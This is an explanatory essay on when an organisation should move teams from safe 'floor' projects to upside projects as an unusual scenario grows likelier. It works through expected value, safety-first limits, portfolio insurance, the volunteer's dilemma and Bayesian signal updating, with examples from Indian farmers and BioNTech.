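# When to move resources from safe projects to an upside scenario that is becoming more likely

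## The decision and a worked example

Most organisations divide their people and money among projects before they know how the coming years will turn out. Safe projects give an acceptable result if events go as expected, while more ambitious ones do well only if events take an unusual course. As evidence for the unusual course builds up, the organisation has to decide whether to take people off the safe projects, how many, and how soon. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, supplies the basic calculation. Economists who study investment have worked on when to delay a move that is hard to undo, and organisational researchers have studied how firms change course in practice.

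A farmer who depends on the monsoon makes the same decision every year on a small scale. She must choose her crops and how much land to plant before she knows when the rains will come. If they come early, the season is long and extra land under a valuable crop pays well. If they come late, she may lose what she spent on it. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues studied what farmers do when their expectations change. They randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana, India, into three groups. Households in 100 villages received a forecast of the monsoon's onset about 40 days ahead, those in 50 villages received an insurance product, and those in the other 100 received neither. The forecast was for an average year, so it was good news for farmers who had expected late rains and bad news for those who had expected early ones.

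Farmers who got good news planted 21 percent more land and were 36 percent more likely to grow a cash crop, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary of the trial from the anti-poverty research network J-PAL. Farmers who got bad news planted 22 percent less land, and those who had expected roughly what the forecast predicted changed nothing. There are weaker signs that farmers with good news also cut back their side businesses and that those with bad news expanded theirs. Severe flooding that year made the effect on profits hard to measure, and the estimates are imprecise. The trial is therefore good evidence that people move resources when their beliefs change, but much weaker evidence on whether these farmers moved the right amount.

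### Terms

Six terms describe the farmer's position and also apply to larger organisations. The *base case* is what the organisation expects if nothing unusual happens. For a farmer who expects late rains, it is a short season. The *upside scenario*, such as an early monsoon, is one in which ambitious projects produce far better results than in the base case. The *floor* is the lowest result the organisation will accept, which for the farmer might be enough income to feed the household until the next harvest.

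A *floor project* is a reliable project used mainly to secure the floor in the base case. An *upside project* pays mostly if the upside scenario happens. In Telangana, rice is slightly closer to a floor project and cotton to an upside project. J-PAL reports that a monsoon three weeks late lowers rice yields by roughly 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent. Floor and upside projects can differ far more than this.

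A *pivot* is a deliberate move of a large share of resources from floor projects to upside projects. It can be made in a series of steps, provided that somebody has decided where the steps are meant to lead. *What is a pivot?* (Kirtley and O'Mahony, 2021) found that young firms seldom changed their whole strategy with a single decision. They dropped or added one element at a time, and only after new information had contradicted or added to what they believed.

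*Strategy Under Uncertainty*, by Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, uses the term "no-regrets moves" for actions that pay off whatever happens, such as cutting costs. Floor projects don't qualify, because they can lose most of their value in the upside scenario, and an organisation that kept too many of them may well regret it. The paper's "options", which are modest first investments that a company can later enlarge or drop, are close to a *pilot*: a small commitment to an upside project, made partly to learn whether the scenario is real.

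In an upside scenario certain projects earn more, even though the scenario itself may be terrible. BioNTech, a German company, spent its early years on cancer therapies that use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. In The Independent's *Vaccine maker recounts 'breakfast table' pivot to COVID work* (2020), the company's chief medical officer, Özlem Türeci, dated the decision to work on a coronavirus vaccine to breakfast on 24 January 2020. Her husband and business partner, Uğur Şahin, had concluded that the outbreak in Wuhan could become a pandemic. BioNTech (2022) reported revenues of €482.3 million for 2020 and €18,976.7 million for 2021, and its finance chief attributed much of the vaccine income to the extraordinary circumstances of the pandemic. The pandemic was an upside scenario for the company's vaccine project, though it was a disaster for almost everybody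 else. BioNTech is a famous success, so its story doesn't show how often such moves succeed. A relief charity's flood teams similarly do the most good in the years when floods are worst, and the charity can prepare for those years while hoping that they never come.

### Ten teams

Take an organisation with ten teams, each of which can work for a year on either a floor project or an upside project. One team's yield depends on its project and on which course events take:

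| Yield of one team per year | Base case | Upside scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Floor team | 10 | 2 |
| Upside team | 1 | 30 |

A floor team might yield so little in the upside scenario because demand has gone elsewhere, or because the problem it works on has stopped mattering. For the organisation as a whole, the yields add up as follows:

| Teams on floor / upside projects | Total in the base case | Total in the upside scenario |
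|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 7 / 3 | 73 | 104 |
| 5 / 5 | 55 | 160 |
| 0 / 10 | 10 | 300 |

Each team that moves lowers the base-case total by 9 and raises the upside total by 28.

The units could stand for profit in hundreds of thousands of euros, patients treated, or research results weighted by importance, but they have to measure how much the results matter to the organisation. A ranking is not enough, because a gain of 28 units must matter about three times as much as a loss of 9. Money is often a poor measure of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly buy the ticket but a pauper cannot, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt the pauper far more. For the same reason, an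 organisation close to bankruptcy should not enter its profits in the table unadjusted.

To compare the two kinds of team, the organisation needs a probability for the upside scenario, that is, a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). Decision theorists often take such a number to express a degree of belief, and for a scenario that will happen once or not at all this is the practical reading. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Suppose the upside scenario has a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the base case:

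- Floor team: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
- Upside team: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

At that probability, the floor team is the better use of people. It will actually yield either 10 or 2, and the average of 9.2 serves only to compare choices before anyone knows which. The standard advice in decision theory is to maximise expected value, in units that measure what matters to the chooser, but this advice is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, lists four major challenges to it, including that reasonable people may be averse to risk in ways the average does not capture.

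The example makes several simplifying assumptions. Only two scenarios are possible. All the teams are equally good at both kinds of work, the tenth upside team yields as much as the first, and moving a team costs nothing. The organisation's choice also does not affect whether the upside scenario happens. That last assumption is safe for a farmer planning around the monsoon, but less safe for a company large enough to create the market it is betting on.

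### Why "more likely than not" is the wrong test

The upside scenario becoming more likely than the base case is not, by itself, a sufficient reason to move resources. Some planning advice comes close to treating it as one. *Using scenario planning as an aid in project portfolio management* (Dye, 2002) describes the decision-maker's job as deciding which scenario is most likely and positioning the organisation accordingly. But the same paper warns managers against settling on a single path, usually the one that seems most probable, because the organisation then finds it hard to adjust. Courtney and colleagues think a strategy built on the most likely outcome works well enough in stable conditions, but is of marginal help at best, and dangerous at worst, when uncertainty is greater.

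The ten-team example shows that moving a team can make sense even when the upside scenario is less likely than the base case. If the upside scenario has a probability of 0.4, a floor team has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and an upside team has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6. Moving a team from floor to upside work therefore gains 5.8 units on average.

Moving a team can lose value even when the upside scenario is more likely than not. If an upside team yielded 6 in that scenario instead of the table's 30, and the scenario's probability rose to 0.6, a floor team would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and an upside team 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.0. Each move would lose 1.2 units, even though upside teams do three times as well as floor teams in the likelier scenario. The gain of 4 in that scenario is too small to make up for the loss of 9 in the other.

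The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, so taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 4. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order and the chance of rain stay the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Acts, states, and outcomes* gives an example with money. Someone who buys a painting to resell it has a 60 percent chance of gaining $20 and a 40 percent chance of losing $50. The purchase will probably make a profit, but its expected value is minus $8.

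People seem to grasp this when the stakes are familiar. In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues asked 74 participants at a public event how probable warm, dry weather would have to be for them to go to the beach in five days' time, and how probable dangerous winds would have to be for them to leave a campsite. *User-oriented forecast system development* (Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants wanted a higher probability for the beach than for the winds. A wasted trip to the beach is not as bad as being in a tent in a gale, but it is worse than a missed beach day. For an organisation, the figure to compare with its estimate is the *break-even probability*, at which moving one more unit of resources neither gains nor loses expected value. This probability depends on the yields, so it is one half only by coincidence.

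### Whether, how much and when

Even when there is a case for moving some teams, how many to move and when are separate decisions. Farmers make similar distinctions. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, about a more recent forecasting programme, lists farmers' decisions as "what, how much, and when to plant". India's Press Information Bureau reports that the programme reached 38.8 million farmers in 2025, and that between 31 and 52 percent of the farmers surveyed adjusted their sowing and land preparation. The others may have been right to keep their plans, since in the Telangana trial a forecast that matched what a farmer already believed gave her no reason to change anything.

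Moving resources makes sense if a single team would be worth more on an upside project than where it is now. In the example, this is true when the upside scenario has a probability of 0.4.

The organisation can move from one to ten teams. At an upside probability of 0.4, moving the tenth team adds as much expected value as moving the first. But if all ten move, the organisation gets 10 units instead of 100 in the base case, which is still more likely. If it cannot survive on 10 units, it has a reason to move fewer teams, but that reason doesn't affect whether it should move the first.

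*When* to move depends on what the organisation could learn by waiting and what it would lose. If a result due in three months will show whether the scenario is real, and a move would be hard to reverse, it may be right to plan for seven upside teams but move none of them until the result is in. But if the upside scenario has already begun, each team left on a floor project for those three months forgoes 7 units, a quarter of the yearly 28.

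People can easily confuse these questions in a meeting. "It is too early" is an answer about timing, but colleagues may hear it as a refusal. "We are pivoting" leaves open how many teams will move. Courtney and colleagues describe the executive's choice as betting big, hedging, or waiting to see. The first two options concern the amount and the third concerns timing, and a firm can hedge this year and bet big the next. Even at BioNTech, the slogan differed from the amount actually moved. According to Projekt Lightspeed's exhibition *Using mRNA technology to produce a COVID-19 vaccine*, Şahin called on the company on 27 January 2020 to redirect all its resources to the vaccine, but specialised teams went on developing cancer therapies in parallel.

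The organisation first works out what its floor projects protect and how much of that it cannot do without. It estimates the probability of the upside scenario and compares it with the break-even probability. It then subtracts the cost of switching and considers whether it would learn enough from waiting or running a pilot to justify the delay. It corrects the yields for the momentum of projects already under way, leaves out money it cannot recover, and counts the attention that new work takes from everything else. Finally, it sets the events that will trigger a review or a move, names the people who decide, and plans how to wind down the projects it leaves.

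## What the floor projects protect

Suppose the organisation with ten teams has to produce at least 40 units a year to stay open. With four floor and six upside teams, it produces 46 units in the base case. With three floor and seven upside teams, it produces 37 and has to close. Four floor teams are enough to keep it open, and a fifth or sixth only adds income.

Investment theorists call a result below the floor *ruin*. In *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, Arzac (1974) places the floor at the level below which an investor has to drastically change how he lives or operates, as in a bankruptcy. For a charity, ruin might mean turning away patients it has promised to treat.

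The organisation can move its six spare teams whenever that raises expected value. Before moving the last four, which maintain the floor, it has to decide how to treat the risk of ruin. It can set a fixed limit on that risk, which no gain elsewhere justifies exceeding, or it can count ruin as a finite loss and accept the risk when the expected gain is large enough. In the example below, the four teams stay until the upside scenario has a probability of 0.95 under the first approach and 0.55 under the second.

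### The floor as a limit

The economist A. D. Roy proposed the best-known rule of this kind in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952). Under his *safety-first* rule, an investor chooses whatever has the lowest probability of ending below the floor. In the example, this excludes both extremes. Ten upside teams yield only 10 units in the base case, and ten floor teams yield only 20 in the upside scenario, so an organisation that never moves anybody can also be ruined. Any division with four to nine floor teams stays above 40 in both scenarios. Roy's rule doesn't distinguish between these six divisions, so the organisation needs another criterion, such as expected value. When the upside scenario has a probability of 0.4, the division with four floor teams has the highest expected value of the six.

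Real results vary more than this, and the probability of ruin is often unknown. According to *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen et al., 2000), investors made the safety-first rule usable with the Chebyshev bound, which needs only the average result and its variance (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread). The chance of ending at or below the floor is at most the variance divided by the square of the distance between the average and the floor. With an average of 70 units, a standard deviation of 10 and a floor of 40, that chance is at most 100/900, or about 11 percent. If the results followed a bell curve, the actual chance would be about 0.1 percent, so the bound can be far too pessimistic.

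*Maximin* requires no probabilities. The organisation picks the option whose worst result is best. Here that is eight floor teams and two upside teams, which yield 82 in the base case and 76 in the upside scenario. No other division of whole teams has a worst result as high as 76. The choice is the same whether the upside scenario has a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. Maximin may therefore suit an organisation that has no idea how likely the scenarios are, but it is of little use to one deciding how to respond to growing evidence.

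A *probability limit* makes more use of the evidence. The organisation chooses the option with the highest expected value among those whose chance of ruin is no greater than a fixed limit, say 5 percent. Moving any of the last four floor teams leads to ruin if the base case happens, so all four stay until the base case has a probability of 5 percent or less, and the upside scenario 95 percent or more. The limit doesn't restrict moving the other six teams.

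Poor farmers are a natural case for putting safety first. Economists often assume that these farmers invest too little in modern techniques because low incomes make them especially averse to risk. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, objects that explaining their behaviour with expected utility theory, the formal theory behind the advice to maximise expected value, requires highly restrictive assumptions. He instead proposes "lexicographic safety first", in which farmers rule out options that are not safe enough, then choose among the rest by profit.

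An organisation has practical reasons to do the same. Nobody may be able to put a convincing figure on the harm of closing a hospital, and managers excited about a new project can easily produce an estimate of its gains that outweighs whatever figure they choose. A limit they fixed beforehand is harder to argue away. A limit also makes sense where other people, often patients and creditors, would bear the ruin without sharing in the gains.

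### Putting a price on ruin

Now suppose that ruin costs an extra 100 units, on top of the yield that the organisation gives up by moving its teams. If *p* is the probability of the upside scenario, moving one team gains 28*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 37*p* − 9, on average. Moving all four gains four times as much but carries a 1 − *p* chance of paying the extra 100. The move therefore pays when

4(37*p* − 9) > 100(1 − *p*),

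that is, when *p* is above 136/248, or about 0.55. The result depends heavily on the price:

| Extra cost of ruin | Moving the last four teams pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 2,090 | 0.95 |

In this example, an organisation that keeps to the 5 percent limit acts as if ruin would lose it an extra 2,090 units, about 21 years of output from ten floor teams in the base case. That could be right for an organisation with a long future, because closing would end all its later years as well as this one. If its managers find the figure absurdly high, their limit is too strict.

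The last four teams should also move together or not at all. If only one of them leaves, the organisation takes on the whole risk of ruin for one team's gain, which is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.80. Once one has left, the other three no longer protect anything. If *p* is 0.7, a manager who considers one team at a time will keep finding that it should stay, although moving all four would gain 37.6 units on average after subtracting the expected loss from ruin. An organisation that prefers to pivot in small steps can move its six spare teams that way.

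Arzac argues for a fixed penalty on the chance of ruin instead of a fixed limit. Under a limit, no gain, however large, can make up for a slight excess of risk. If *p* is 0.949, the chance of ruin is 5.1 percent, and a 5 percent limit rules out the move even if an upside team would yield 30,000 units instead of 30. Such a limit conflicts with two axioms of expected utility theory. *Continuity* requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better. An investor who accepts the theory's axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin has to rank options by expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times the chance of ruin. The calculation with the extra 100 has this form.

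A limit on the chance of ruin can even lead to a choice that would be wrong however much weight the investor gives to avoiding ruin. In Arzac's example, an investor chooses among three mixtures of two assets. Their expected wealth is 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12, and their chances of ruin are 35, 55 and 75 percent. With a limit of 60 percent, the investor takes the middle one. But tossing a coin between the other two gives the same 55 percent chance of ruin and a higher expected wealth of about 1.0.

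This argument will not persuade someone who rejects the axioms, as Roumasset does for poor farmers. A strict limit also has a more ordinary problem, which is that few organisations can tell a probability of 0.94 from one of 0.96, yet that difference would determine what four teams work on. Errors in setting a penalty for ruin matter less, since doubling the penalty from 500 to 1,000 raises the threshold only from 0.83 to 0.90. It therefore seems best to use a penalty where the organisation itself would bear most of the ruin, and to keep limits for obligations to other people, after checking what penalty each limit implies.

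Both approaches treat every result below the floor as equally bad. This is about right for a company facing bankruptcy, and Jansen et al. suggest that investors may do better to treat all returns below the survival level as equally risky. But it is wrong for a charity whose shortfall would mean feeding 370 people instead of 400. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* describes how economists after Roy developed *lower partial moments*, which take account of the size of a shortfall as well as its probability. If size matters, the organisation can again move its last four teams one by one, because the first departure leaves it only 3 units short of 40 in the base case and each later one adds 9 to the shortfall.

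An organisation may already be below the floor. If it had only three teams, all on floor projects, it would get 30 units in the base case and close anyway. Its floor teams would then protect nothing, and an upside project might be its only chance of survival. Arzac's formula implies that an organisation in this position should take risks, and he cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors in support.

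### What investors do about a floor

Investors who want to keep a floor and still share in the gains have a method called *constant-proportion portfolio insurance*. Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, a reprint of their 1988 article, describe it as a rule for dividing money between shares, which are risky, and treasury bills, which are safe:

exposure = *m* × (wealth − floor)

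The *cushion* is wealth minus the floor, and *exposure* is the amount held in shares. The investor chooses a multiplier *m* and sets exposure to *m* times the cushion. With wealth of 100, a floor of 80 and *m* = 3, the cushion is 20, so the investor puts 60 in shares and 40 in bills. If shares then fall by 10 percent, the 60 becomes 54, wealth falls to 94 and the cushion falls to 14. The rule now sets exposure at 42, so the investor sells shares worth 12. As losses shrink the cushion, the investor holds fewer shares, and none once the cushion is gone.

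This protects the floor only if the investor can sell in time. If the 60 suddenly falls by a third, the remaining 40 and the 40 in bills add up to exactly 80, and any larger fall breaks the floor. In general, the floor holds through a sudden fall of up to 1/*m*, so a higher multiplier brings larger gains in a rising market but less protection against a crash. In *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in the Presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, Cont and Tankov (2009) note that the risk of breaking the floor disappears in models where prices move smoothly and investors trade continuously, but is considerable in real markets and grows with the multiplier. In *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading*, Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005) call this *gap risk* and trace it to price jumps and limits on when investors can trade.

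The method also does badly when prices fall and then recover. If the shares in the example recover fully after their 10 percent fall, the investor ends with 98.7 instead of 100, because they sold some shares at the low price and missed part of the recovery.

An organisation can still use the idea of a cushion, the amount by which its secure result exceeds the floor, to decide how much to risk. Its total size is a poor guide. In the example, ten floor teams yield 100 in the base case and the floor is 40, so the cushion is 60. The multiplier *m* should depend on the worst loss that could happen before anyone can react. In the base case an upside team yields 90 percent less than a floor team, so *m* can be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The organisation can therefore expose about 67 units, or six whole teams, the same number as before. With *m* = 3, the rule would allow all ten teams to move,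 and the base case would then ruin the organisation.

Savings also add to the cushion. A reserve worth 18 units can replace two floor teams for a year, but if the base case happens and the organisation spends the reserve, it will need both teams again the next year.

The constant adjustment does not carry over from investing to projects. An investor can sell a fifth of her shares in an afternoon, while a team may need months to return to its old work, and its customers may have left by then. An upside project also has no daily price to show that it is failing. The organisation should therefore assume that it can't correct the division of teams between reviews, and choose a number of upside teams that it could withstand losing completely in that time.

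### Who else secures the floor

A company usually has to protect its own solvency, but organisations often share other floors. For example, several charities in a district may each be able to keep a basic clinic open. If one of them does, nobody goes without treatment, and the others are free to work on something more ambitious. Each would therefore prefer that another charity provide the clinic, and if they all leave it to someone else, no clinic stays open.

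*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a simple game. Each of *n* organisations decides whether to stay or leave. Staying costs *c*. If at least one stays, the floor holds for all of them. If none stays, each loses *a*, which is larger than *c*. An organisation therefore does best to leave if another is staying, and to stay if none is.

To find the chance that everyone leaves, suppose that each organisation leaves with the same probability *q*. If it stays, it pays *c* for certain. If it leaves, it loses *a* only when the other *n* − 1 have all left too, which has a probability of *q*^(*n*−1). In equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own choice, the two must cost the same:

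*c* = *a* × *q*^(*n*−1)

Solving for *q* and multiplying over all *n* organisations gives the chance that everyone leaves, (*c*/*a*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). With a cost-to-loss ratio *c*/*a* of 0.2, this is 4 percent for two organisations and 13 percent for five, and it approaches 20 percent as the number grows. Having more organisations makes the floor less safe because each relies more on the rest. On average, they do no better than if each had stayed.

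Such a ratio could arise in the ten-team example. Suppose several organisations of this kind share a floor that any one of them can secure with four teams, and each loses 100 units if the floor fails in the base case. When the probability of the upside scenario is one third, an organisation that keeps its four teams on the floor gives up 13.3 units of expected gains, while the expected loss from having no floor is 66.7 units, so the ratio is 0.2. When that probability reaches about 0.43, the ratio is 0.5, and the chance that every organisation leaves is 25 percent with two organisations and 42 percent with five. As evidence for the upside scenario grows, the floor can therefore become unsafe well before the base case becomes unlikely.

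These figures depend on strong assumptions. The organisations choose at the same time, without communicating. They have identical costs and losses, know what these are, and care only about their own results. Only one needs to stay, and each additional one that does bears the full cost without adding any benefit. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, changed one of these assumptions by letting the players watch each other. Each player then has to decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will volunteer first.

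The danger is greater if the floor needs more than one organisation. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version in which at least *k* players must volunteer, and volunteers pay the cost even if the effort fails. With *k* = 2, if only one organisation stays, it pays *c* and still loses *a*, so once every organisation has left, none has a reason to return alone.

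Experiments support only half of the theory. The economist Mancur Olson, quoted in *Let George Do It*, argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing enough of a shared good. In the laboratory tests that Goeree, Holt and Smith report in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but it also became rarer for nobody to volunteer, contrary to the theory. The researchers could explain this by assuming some randomness in people's choices. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), in most other experiments individuals also contribute less in larger groups, but the chance that somebody contributes typically does not fall.

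In a more realistic setting, even the individual effect disappeared. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate user comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate 30 more comments, and promised every member €0.90 if at least one person did. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. At those rates, a team of three has roughly a one in ten chance of getting no volunteers, while a team of 300 gets about 150 when it needs only one. Team size did affect volunteering when the researchers told other workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the payment.

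The people in these experiments gave up only a few minutes or a small sum. An organisation giving up its best opportunity in years may behave more as the theory predicts. But the results suggest that a shared floor can fail because everyone leaves, or that several organisations may keep guarding it when one would be enough. Workers in the Hillenbrand study were also more likely to volunteer if they believed somebody else would, so an organisation that announces it will stay might cause others to stay unnecessarily.

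The players can remedy both problems by talking to each other. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can communicate freely. They can then agree that one of them stays and, if they wish, that the others help pay for it. Organisations tempted to let others run the experiments can make a similar agreement.

Another organisation's promise to maintain the floor projects also changes the ruin calculation. If there is a 0.8 chance that it will do so, leaving them leads to ruin in only one in five base cases. Moving the last four teams is then worthwhile when *p* is above one third instead of 0.55, and under a 5 percent limit on the chance of ruin, they can move at 0.75 instead of 0.95. But the other organisation is probably reading the same evidence about the upside scenario and may want to leave at the same time. The 0.8 should therefore be the chance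 that it stays after the scenario has become likely and this organisation has left, which may be much lower than the chance that it stays another year if nothing changes.

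## Judging how likely the upside scenario has become

A probability threshold, such as 0.55 for moving the last four teams, is useful only if the organisation can estimate how likely the upside scenario is. This is hard because the scenario may never have happened before and evidence for it usually arrives gradually. A reasonable method is to start with how often similar changes have happened, then adjust the estimate for each new piece of evidence according to how much more likely that evidence is under one scenario than the other.

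### Updating with likelihood ratios

Suppose the managers of the organisation with ten teams give the upside scenario a 10 percent probability. A large customer then asks for work that only an upside team can do. The managers think such a request had a 60 percent chance in the upside scenario and a 20 percent chance in the base case. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its probability in the upside scenario divided by its probability in the base case, so here it is 3.

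The request raises the probability of the upside scenario from 10 percent to 25 percent. Suppose 1,000 organisations are in the same position. The upside scenario is real for 100, and 60 of those get the request. The base case holds for the other 900, and 180 of those get it too. Of the 240 organisations with a request, 60 are therefore in the upside scenario, which is 25 percent.

The calculation is quicker with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then becomes

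new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. If three independent signals arrive, each with a ratio of 3, the odds triple each time:

| Signals received | Odds | Probability of the upside scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Not receiving an expected signal is also evidence. The customer had a 40 percent chance of staying silent in the upside scenario and an 80 percent chance in the base case. Silence is therefore half as likely in the upside scenario, and it lowers that scenario's probability from 10 to about 5 percent. Managers who record the requests they receive, but not the ones they expected and didn't get, will overestimate the probability.

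### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each scenario. Signals that agree because the scenario is real can meet this condition, but they fail it if something else could have produced all of them.

Suppose the three signals are the customer's request, a competitor's new division and an enthusiastic article in the trade press. If the customer, the competitor and the journalist all read the same consultant's report, then anyone who knew about the request should have expected the other two signals, whichever scenario was true. The second and third signals then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 25 percent.

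In the ten-team example, moving one of the six spare teams gains 37*p* − 9 units on average. When *p* is 25 percent, the gain is a quarter of a unit, barely worth the trouble. When *p* is 75 percent, the gain is nearly 19 units, and the probability is also high enough to justify moving the last four teams if ruin carries an extra penalty of 100. The same three pieces of news can therefore justify changing almost nothing or moving all ten teams, depending on whether the managers noticed the report.

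When signals overlap only in part, as they often do, the managers should ask how likely each new signal was in each scenario, *given the signals they already had*. If the competitor's division and the article each have a ratio of 1.5 on that basis, the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, and the probability is about 43 percent.

A practical test is to assume the base case still holds and look for a single cause, such as a subsidy or a period of cheap credit, that could explain several of the signals. If there is one, the best signal to look for next is one that this cause could not have produced, such as orders from a country without the subsidy.

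### Choosing indicators and a starting probability

People tend to watch for signals that they would expect to see in the upside scenario. That is only half of what matters, because the same signals may be just as common without it. The table compares three possible indicators, again starting from 10 percent:

| Indicator | Chance in upside scenario | Chance in base case | Probability if seen | Probability if not seen |
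|---|---|---|---|---|
| More press coverage | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| A large customer's request | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| A customer signs a five-year contract | 12% | 2% | 40% | 9% |

Press coverage is very weak evidence that the upside scenario has become more likely. The five-year contract would be strong evidence, but it is unlikely in either scenario, so the organisation learns little from its absence. It makes sense to watch one or two rare indicators like this alongside a more common one. A pilot can also produce new evidence.

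Managers should write down both percentages before they know whether the signal has arrived, because afterwards they can easily argue that almost any event was to be expected in the scenario they favour.

The starting probability, before anyone looks at the evidence, should come from a *base rate*, the frequency of such changes in comparable cases. If an industry has gone through a similar upheaval about once every 50 years, the chance in any one year is about 2 percent, and the chance that at least one has begun within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10 percent.

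Few industries have enough comparable cases to establish a single starting probability, so the organisation should try several. With three independent signals, a starting probability of 5 percent rises to 59 percent, and one of 20 percent rises to 87 percent. Moving the spare teams is right either way. With only one signal, the results are 14 and 43 percent, and the decision depends on which starting probability the managers believe.

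### False alarms and delay

Sometimes the upside scenario begins at an unknown date, and the organisation has to notice that it has begun. Statisticians first studied this problem in factories, where a machine may start making bad parts at any time. *Quickest change detection* is the theory of how to detect such a change quickly without too many *false alarms*, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines as declaring a change before it has occurred. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) points out that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays, so an observer who wants to detect the change sooner has to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

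The mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for one version of the problem in 1963. The observer tracks the probability that the change has already happened. Before each new signal, they raise this probability slightly, because the change may have come since the last one. When the signal arrives, they multiply the odds of a change by the signal's likelihood ratio. They declare a change the first time the probability reaches a fixed threshold.

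Suppose the upside scenario has a 2 percent chance of beginning in any month in which it has not yet begun. Each month brings either a favourable signal with a ratio of 3 or an unfavourable one with a ratio of one third. Starting from certainty that nothing has changed, a run of favourable months has this effect:

| Favourable months in a row | Probability that the scenario has begun |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
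| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 6 | 96% |

An unfavourable fourth month would bring the probability down from 45 to 22 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the organisation acts after four good months and may be wrong up to half the time, whereas with a threshold of 95 percent it waits for six good months and is wrong at most one time in 20. If the scenario has begun, the six spare teams lose 28 units between them by waiting the two extra months. The right threshold therefore depends on how that loss compares with the loss from moving the teams when the scenario has not begun.

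Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of all rules with the same limit on the probability of a false alarm, but only if the observer knows how often changes happen and how signals behave before and after one. Few organisations know both. A rule called CUSUM requires only knowledge of how signals behave. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. This total tends to fall before the change and rise after it, and the rule raises an alarm once the total is far enough above its lowest point. A manager who can't estimate the probability of a change may still be able to decide that one false alarm in ten years is acceptable, and can set the CUSUM threshold to match.

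An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), it is the best way to catch a change at the moment it occurs, but it loses information by ignoring everything earlier. Similarly, a company that reacts to each quarter's sales separately may miss a slow build-up of moderately good quarters because none of them is remarkable.

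Evidence also goes out of date if the scenario can end as well as begin. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) models someone who can pay to find out about conditions that switch back and forth. Between checks, a rational person's probability drifts back towards the long-run average. Suppose an organisation is 75 percent sure that conditions are favourable, and in the long run they are favourable 10 percent of the time. If the drift has a continuous rate of 0.5 per year, the organisation should be only about 49 percent sure after a year without news.

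Barilla finds that the best policy eventually settles into either checking at regular intervals or not checking at all. Somebody who starts out knowing little can also fall into a "learning trap" and never find it worthwhile to check, even though a better-informed person with the same costs would keep checking. An organisation that has never studied the upside scenario may be in this trap.

### When people react too much or too little

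Few managers calculate likelihood ratios, so it matters how their unaided judgement goes wrong. Some react too early. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to X-ray-based manufacturing, thought the shift was fundamental and moved significant resources to the method, but the shift never came. Others react too late, as Schwinn did when it dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American bicycle market. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) recount both stories, warn against reading much into them, and test in the laboratory when each mistake is likely.

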